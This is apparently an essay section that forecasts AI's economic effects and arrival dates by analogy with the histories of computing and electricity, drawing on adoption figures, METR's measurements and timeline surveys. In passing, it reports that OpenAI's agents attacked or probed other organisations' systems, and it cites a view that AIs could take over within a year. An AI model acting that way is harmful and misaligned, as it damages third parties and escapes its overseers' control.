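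The economist Carlota Perez thinks computing has yet to bring widely shared prosperity, so she would not count 1995–2004 as its main payoff. *A Sustainable Golden Age Could Lie Ahead* (Perez, 2021) describes five technological revolutions since the eighteenth century, in which such prosperity follows decades of turbulence and usually a financial crash. She thinks computing will reach this stage only if governments adopt the right policies. She may be right, but her forecast is almost impossible to score because it gives no date and depends on what governments do.

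### AI as a "normal technology"

Pethokoukis applied Solow's sentence to AI in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Krugman notes that several commentators have since relied heavily on electrification as a guide to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case for a slow spread of AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI will affect the economy gradually, through people and institutions that take time to change. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

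*AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of a method from its use in products and from the spread of those products. Narayanan's slides for the paper illustrate this with programming. A language model is an invention, and a code editor built around it is a product. Individuals adopt the editor early to make simple apps. Software might later change so much that everyone has programs made for them. A model's test scores measure progress in the invention but are a poor guide to how quickly the later stages will follow.

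Narayanan also reports that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. If AI made those hours 25% more productive, output per hour across the economy would rise by about 0.1% to 0.9% in total, not per year.

The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual early effects wouldn't by themselves put AI in the same reference class as earlier technologies. The objection is fair, because a slow start is compatible with almost any later course. But the essay also concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. Its main concern is whether AI will change what it means to be human, which productivity figures can't settle.

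The delay could be shorter for AI than it was for electricity if AI systems can do much of the complementary work. They can write software, draft training material and suggest how to reorganise an office, whereas electric motors could not help redesign factories. Managers would still need to approve the changes, and customers would still need to accept them.

### Fast uptake, slow effect

Businesses are taking up AI quickly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports Census figures showing that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, or about 6 percentage points a year. Electric motors' share of factory power rose by just over 1 point a year between 1899 and 1904. This comparison overstates how much faster AI is spreading, because a firm may count as a user if a few of its staff draft emails with AI,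 whereas the figures for motors measure how much of the factories' power they supplied.

Revenue is harder to inflate in this way, because someone has to pay. *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (Business Times, 2026) and *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) give annualised figures for the summer of 2026. Both companies had almost no revenue in 2022. Even if all the money came from American customers, their combined revenue would be about a third of 1% of US output. Sichel's figures for hardware and software in 1987–93 add up to 1.6% of national income, still too little to lift productivity growth much. Spending may understate what users gain, but AI could well be too small, for now, to show up clearly in productivity figures.

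AI's effect on companies' results lags behind their use of it. McKinsey (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These figures are managers' own reports, and a firm can benefit from AI without being able to trace the benefit, but one would expect a flat share while companies are still reorganising.

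*AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. If writing code takes a third of the time needed to produce a release, writing it instantly would raise the number of releases by only 50% until the other work speeds up too.

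American output per hour grew by more than 2% a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than before the pandemic. It is too early to credit AI with much of this. The first good years of the 1990s boom also looked as if they might be temporary, and Narayanan's estimate of working hours implies that AI's contribution could only be small. But a small effect so far does not show that AI will be slow to raise productivity. ChatGPT is less than four years old, and electricity's effect would not have been detectable in the productivity figures four years after Edison's first power stations opened.

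## How far the computing cases carry over to AI

Electricity took about 39 years to produce a surge in factory productivity, and a forecaster could try to apply this lag, or one of several others, to AI. The table lists the main lags. Its last column is a judgement about what people mostly had to wait for.

| From | To | Lag in years | What people waited for |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDVAC plan, 1945 | Manchester Baby, 1948 | 3 | A workable memory |
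| Baby, 1948 | FORTRAN, 1957 | 9 | Better hardware, then programmers' labour |
| Alto, 1973 | Macintosh, 1984 | 11 | Cheaper hardware |
| Magic Link, 1994 | iPhone, 2007 | 13 | Components and mobile networks |
| Baby, 1948 | VisiCalc, 1979 | 31 | Cheaper hardware |
| Power stations, 1881 | Factory productivity surge, about 1920 | 39 | Cheaper power and new factories |
| Fifth Generation plan, 1981 | Computers that converse fluently, about 2022 | 41 | A method nobody had |
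| Baby, 1948 | Productivity boom, 1995 | 47 | More computers and reorganised work |
| Analytical Engine, 1837 | Zuse's Z3, 1941 | 104 | Components and a customer |

Most of these waits ended when something changed outside the original project. The cases differ most in whether anyone could measure what was missing. Forecasters could track the price of memory from year to year, but nobody could have measured how far ICOT was from a method for handling ordinary language.

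The lags also vary by stage. Getting from a design to a working machine took 3 to 104 years, and getting from an early working version to a successful product took 11 to 31 years. The lag before an effect on productivity looks more regular, at 39 and 47 years, but there are only two cases.

### The choice of starting date

To apply the computing lags to AI, a forecaster has to decide which AI system corresponds to the Baby. One candidate is AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and convinced many researchers that such networks worked. Another is ChatGPT, released in 2022.

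| Computing milestone | Years after the Baby | Counted from 2012 | Counted from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRAN | 9 | 2021 | 2031 |
| VisiCalc | 31 | 2043 | 2053 |
| Productivity boom | 47 | 2059 | 2069 |

Neither AlexNet nor ChatGPT matches the Baby well. AlexNet was also a demonstration, but it could only classify images, while the Baby was general-purpose. ChatGPT is general-purpose, but the public started using it at once, whereas the Baby was never used for practical work.

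A forecaster could also match a later pair of events. ChatGPT could be AI's FORTRAN, because it let people give a machine instructions in something close to their own language. The productivity boom came 38 years after FORTRAN, and counting 38 years from ChatGPT's release in 2022 gives 2060. But ChatGPT could just as well be AI's VisiCalc, because people with no training could use it. The boom came 16 years after VisiCalc, which gives 2038. If ChatGPT matches VisiCalc, AI took ten years from AlexNet to reach the same point that computing took 31 years to reach. If the last stage speeds up by the same factor, the 16 years shrink to about five, and the boom arrives in 2027.

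So the same history gives dates from 2027 to 2069, and it gives no way to choose between them because computing happened only once. The events of 1948 don't determine which AI system resembles the Baby, or whether AI should keep computing's pace. The forecaster has to make those judgements about AI before the history is useful.

### Karpathy's 1960s

In a June 2025 talk called *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, compared language models to the operating systems of the 1960s. ikyle.me's *Andrej Karpathy* reproduces his chapter notes, which describe AI as at "computing circa ~1960s". According to the transcript in CEO Interviews' *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), he argued that computation for these models is still expensive, so companies concentrate it in large central machines that customers share over a network. He also thought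 the tools were immature.

The comparison holds best for centralized machines, although the economics have changed. In the 1960s a bigger mainframe did more work per dollar. Today the saving comes from serving many people at once. The hardware must read a language model's parameters from memory for each word the model produces. If the parameters fill 100 gigabytes and the hardware reads 1,000 gigabytes a second, a single user gets ten words a second. If the machine serves 50 users together, each reading can produce a word for all of them, so a word costs about a fiftieth as much. Karpathy noted that small Apple desktop computers already ran some models fairly well, but he thought AI's equivalent of the personal computer had not arrived.

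Shared access also carries over to AI, though on a very different scale, since MIT's time-sharing system could handle only 30 people at once. Karpathy himself pointed out that AI has spread in the opposite direction from early computing. The army got ENIAC first, for ballistics, but ordinary people got ChatGPT at the same time as governments or earlier, and he used it largely for questions like how to boil an egg.

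Like early computing, AI is expensive for the companies that build the models, but it is much less expensive for their customers. An IBM 701 rented for at least $12,000 a month in 1953. The research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted by the AI blogger Zvi in *AI #197*, calculated that a $200-a-month Claude subscription allows up to $11,726 worth of use at the prices Anthropic charges developers. Even before adjusting for inflation, a heavy user on that plan pays at most a sixtieth of what IBM's customers did. The subscription price may not last, since few companies can sell so far below list price indefinitely.

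Karpathy's complaint about tools has become outdated the fastest. In a 2025 talk he said that typing to a chatbot felt like using an operating system through a text terminal, and that nobody had invented a general graphical interface for it. He had built a demonstration of an app that turns photographs of menus into pictures of the dishes. That took him a few hours, but adding logins, payments and hosting took another week, mostly spent clicking through web pages. AI agents can now do much of that clicking. Zvi's *AI #196* describes a user who spent 70 hours over two months producing software that, by an AI model's estimate, would once have taken at least 7,000 hours. Such an estimate is weak evidence of a hundredfold saving, but tools have clearly improved since the talk.

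Karpathy's comparison described how the industry was organised and was not meant as a timeline. If it were used as one, with 2025 corresponding to 1965, AI's equivalent of VisiCalc would arrive in 2039. He based his own view of timing on self-driving cars. In 2013 a friend took him for a faultless half-hour ride in one around Palo Alto, and he concluded that the problem was nearly solved. Engineers were still working on it twelve years later, so when people called 2025 the year of AI agents, he preferred to speak of the decade of agents.

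### What the early computers lacked

AI's lags should be shorter than computing's, partly because AI companies can reach anyone who already has a phone and an internet connection. They don't have to wait for people to buy new hardware, as the makers of VisiCalc and several other products in the table did.

AI was also useful for many tasks from the start. The Baby was general-purpose, but only because someone could write a program for any calculation, and writing the programs took decades. A language model can attempt a new task as soon as a user describes it, so the second and third markers of arrival, a working machine and general-purpose software, came at almost the same time.

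The remaining difference, which could matter much more, is how strongly the technology speeds up its own development. If AI systems do a large share of AI research, progress speeds up and produces better systems, which speed it up further. Computing had a mild version of this, since programmers used compilers to write better compilers. In 2026 several groups tried to measure how strong the effect is in AI.

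One approach tracks the length of tasks AI can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and estimates a model's *time horizon*, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), according to figures from METR and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). Anthropic gives a doubling time of roughly four months. At that rate the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, in mid-2028.

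This extrapolation is fragile. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its task set has too few long tasks. The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that it is about 20 times longer for software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter for tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies. Its author had expected the first factor to be about 4 rather than 20. Applied to Opus 4.6 for illustration, these factors turn 12 hours into 240 for the easily checked tasks and 4 to 6 for the randomly picked ones. A horizon of one working year would then arrive in early 2027 for the former and around the end of 2028 for the latter.

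The writer Ramez Naam thinks that even this is too generous. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI to argue that real research work is much messier than the tests and that AI manages far shorter stretches of it. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than the popular forecasts implied. Four months is a short period, and he has little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail. But how AI performs on work that a company needs done is better evidence of its usefulness than how it performs on an automatically marked test.

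### Twice as fast

AI companies also publish figures on how much of their own work they have automated. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Reuters, 2026) reports that, by another of the company's measures, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings for this measure. At OpenAI, people still had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026).

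These figures don't measure whether research is going faster. A company could automate most of its typing and still wait just as long for its experiments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses the speed of progress directly. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined test scores for unreleased models.

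METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines many tests. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

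Anthropic's employees reported a much bigger effect. In informal polls, those using its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these answers little weight, but they may be consistent with its estimate. If half the time in a research project is spent waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes everything else 12 times faster, the project still takes 54% of the original time. Research then goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

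The doubling is an uncertain estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two caveats from METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Outsiders can't resolve this uncertainty because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

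Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removals by arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster too. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much. He also repeated METR's finding that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

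Estimates of the speed-up have been rising. As Zvi recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated it at 1.5 times or more in its documentation for Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 in a later document for a smaller model. METR reached 1.9 by including models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump in the spring and otherwise no change of pace.

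A doubling of the pace of research would be new in this history, but it would not automatically halve the lags in the table, because people were seldom waiting for research. With research moving twice as fast, FORTRAN would have arrived sooner, but factories would have switched to electric power only slightly earlier, if at all.

### Power, chips and pauses

AI companies' spending on hardware can't keep growing as it has. According to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), the four companies planned to invest 77% more than the year before. Three more years at that rate would bring their annual spending to about $4 trillion in 2029, more than a tenth of American output. Gordon Moore did a similar calculation for chip factories in 1995 and expected growth to slow.

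Electricity is a more immediate limit. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts the biggest site in operation at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Nobody can double that every few months, because power stations and transmission lines take years to build. However, METR saw no evidence of serious obstacles to Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, computation or data. It had changed its mind several times during the assessment and said it had no confidence in the conclusion.

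Companies can also slow down on purpose, which hardly anyone in the early history of computing had reason to do. OpenAI held back training several times in 2026 after its agents attacked or probed other organisations' systems. In September it shelved a planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, though by late November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. So far these pauses have delayed progress by weeks or months, which matters quite a lot to a forecast measured in months but not to one measured in decades.

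### Forecasts from 2027 to 2116

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over its own development within a few years. The group now revises its forecasts every few months. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an *automated coder* from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means an AI so good that a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

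In August the AI Futures Project largely stopped relying on time horizons, partly because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. It gave more weight to *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Its simplest model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would provide an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the model predicts an automated coder in May 2028.

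The model is not very sensitive to current uplift. If uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered about the lowest plausible value, the date would be less than two years later, in spring 2030. The doubling time matters more, but the evidence for it is poor and comes largely from two surveys of Anthropic's staff, seven months apart, which gave 1.25 and 4. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's programming tool and the second is a geometric mean.

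METR's report then sharply changed the group's forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. A company would then do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. They estimate that AI is now speeding up progress 1.7 times, which is the result of attributing 80% of a doubling to AI (2<sup>0.8</sup> ≈ 1.7). Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%.

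Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) surveyed a panel of experts and people with good forecasting records. In July, Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, listed its dates for two definitions of general AI. Sarma and colleagues report the medians from a large 2023 survey of AI researchers.

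| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
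| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

Part of the spread in forecasts comes from the definitions. Respondents to the 2023 survey expected machines that can do every task 69 years before machines that do every job, although the two sound much alike. Sarma and colleagues note that rewording a question about a single event can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. They also find that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, disagree widely.

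The age of the forecasts explains some of the rest, because every other forecast in the table came before METR's report. Several people have changed their minds since. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Zvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that others are overreacting to one report.

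The history of computing suggests a crude correction, which is to multiply the forecast wait by about four. The chess milestone forecast in 1957 took four times as long as expected, and FORTRAN took nearly five times as long. The end of 2027 is about 13 months after November 2026, and multiplying that by four gives the spring of 2031, which would still be early by most people's standards. It isn't obvious that the correction should apply, though, since the AI Futures Project's latest large error was to expect the speed-up too late.

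### Talent and money in 2026

AI has extraordinary talent and money, even compared with PARC or General Magic. But disappointing projects had both too, so a better sign is that people depend on AI for their own work. Karpathy, for example, described outages at the main providers as "an intelligence brownout".

That is strong evidence that today's systems are valuable. It is weaker evidence about the prospects for a superhuman researcher, just as the profits from expert systems were weaker evidence about the prospects for ICOT's computers. Whether the teams can name their main obstacle matters more for that question. METR's changing view of the bottlenecks suggests that even people with access to the data aren't sure what the main obstacle is.

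Backus's group kept saying that FORTRAN was six months away, whereas at the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecast date for an automated coder moved more than a year earlier in one quarter. That would be a good sign if the estimates were independent of the prevailing mood, but they may not be, since forecasters read one another and many of them reacted to the same report in the same fortnight.

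It is also late to speak of recognising AI in advance, because it already has users, revenue and results, including a reported proof by Claude and a mathematician of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Those who recognised this period in advance did so around 2012, when the evidence was AlexNet and a few small research groups.

### Forecasting by analogy

In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) tested whether comparing cases helps. They asked experts to predict the decisions people had made in eight real conflicts. Experts using their unaided judgement were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Other experts listed similar past cases, rated how similar each was, and matched its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the conflict. An administrator then derived forecasts from their answers, and 46% of these forecasts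 were right. Among experts who thought of at least two cases and knew the closest one first-hand, the figure was 60%.

This supports writing comparisons down and scoring them before deriving a forecast, but much of it doesn't transfer to AI. The experts chose from a short list of possible decisions, which is easier than naming a year. Conflicts are also common enough for people to have lived through several, while nobody forecasting AI has first-hand experience of the arrival of electricity.

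Two past cases are too few to bound AI's lag reliably, even if they match AI perfectly. If the lags for electricity, computing and AI all came from the same process, AI's would be equally likely to be the shortest, the middle or the longest, so it would have a two-in-three chance of falling outside the range of 39 to 47 years. With *n* past cases that chance is 2/(*n* + 1), so getting it down to 5% would take 39 technologies like electricity, which is more than the world has had.

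A forecaster can find more cases by widening the reference class, but the forecast then depends mostly on which class they choose. Three choices are reasonable for AI. If it is a general-purpose technology, the cases suggest it will take decades to arrive. If it is a software product for computers people already own, the precedent is VisiCalc, which went from idea to sale in about a year and a half. If the relevant class is enthusiasts' predictions of machine intelligence, the lesson is to multiply the predicted time by four or more.

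### Physical and technical limits

Some people would ignore history and start from physics, because anyone can pick a past technology to suit an argument. Those who think experts are too cautious can cite the Wright brothers, and those who think experts are too hopeful can cite flying cars. Physical measurements are harder to fit to a chosen conclusion. In the 1930s the trend in conventional explosives gave no hint of the atomic bomb, but the masses of atomic nuclei did, because they imply that splitting all the nuclei in a kilogram of uranium releases nearly 20 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT.

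The same approach also applies to AI. The Landauer limit implies that erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. At that limit, the 20 watts that run a human brain would be enough for about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures a second, millions of times the 10<sup>15</sup> computations a second that Cotra assumed for the brain. The largest AI data centre uses as much power as 47 million brains. Physics therefore leaves much room for more efficient machines, and anyone who expects AI to stall near its present level needs a reason other than physical limits.

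Neither calculation shows when a technology will arrive. A physicist could work out from nuclear masses how large the explosion would be, but until the discovery of fission in December 1938 nobody knew how to set one off. The laws of physics also allowed the VisiCalc spreadsheet in 1948, 31 years before its release.

More ordinary and temporary limits did help with timing, such as the price of 32 kilobytes of memory or the number of index registers in an IBM 704. For AI in 2026, the equivalents are the cost of completing a task without human help, the electricity available to data centres, and the share of research time that people spend waiting for experiments. Outsiders can track the first two fairly easily. The third determines how far AI can speed up its own development, but the companies own almost all the data on it.
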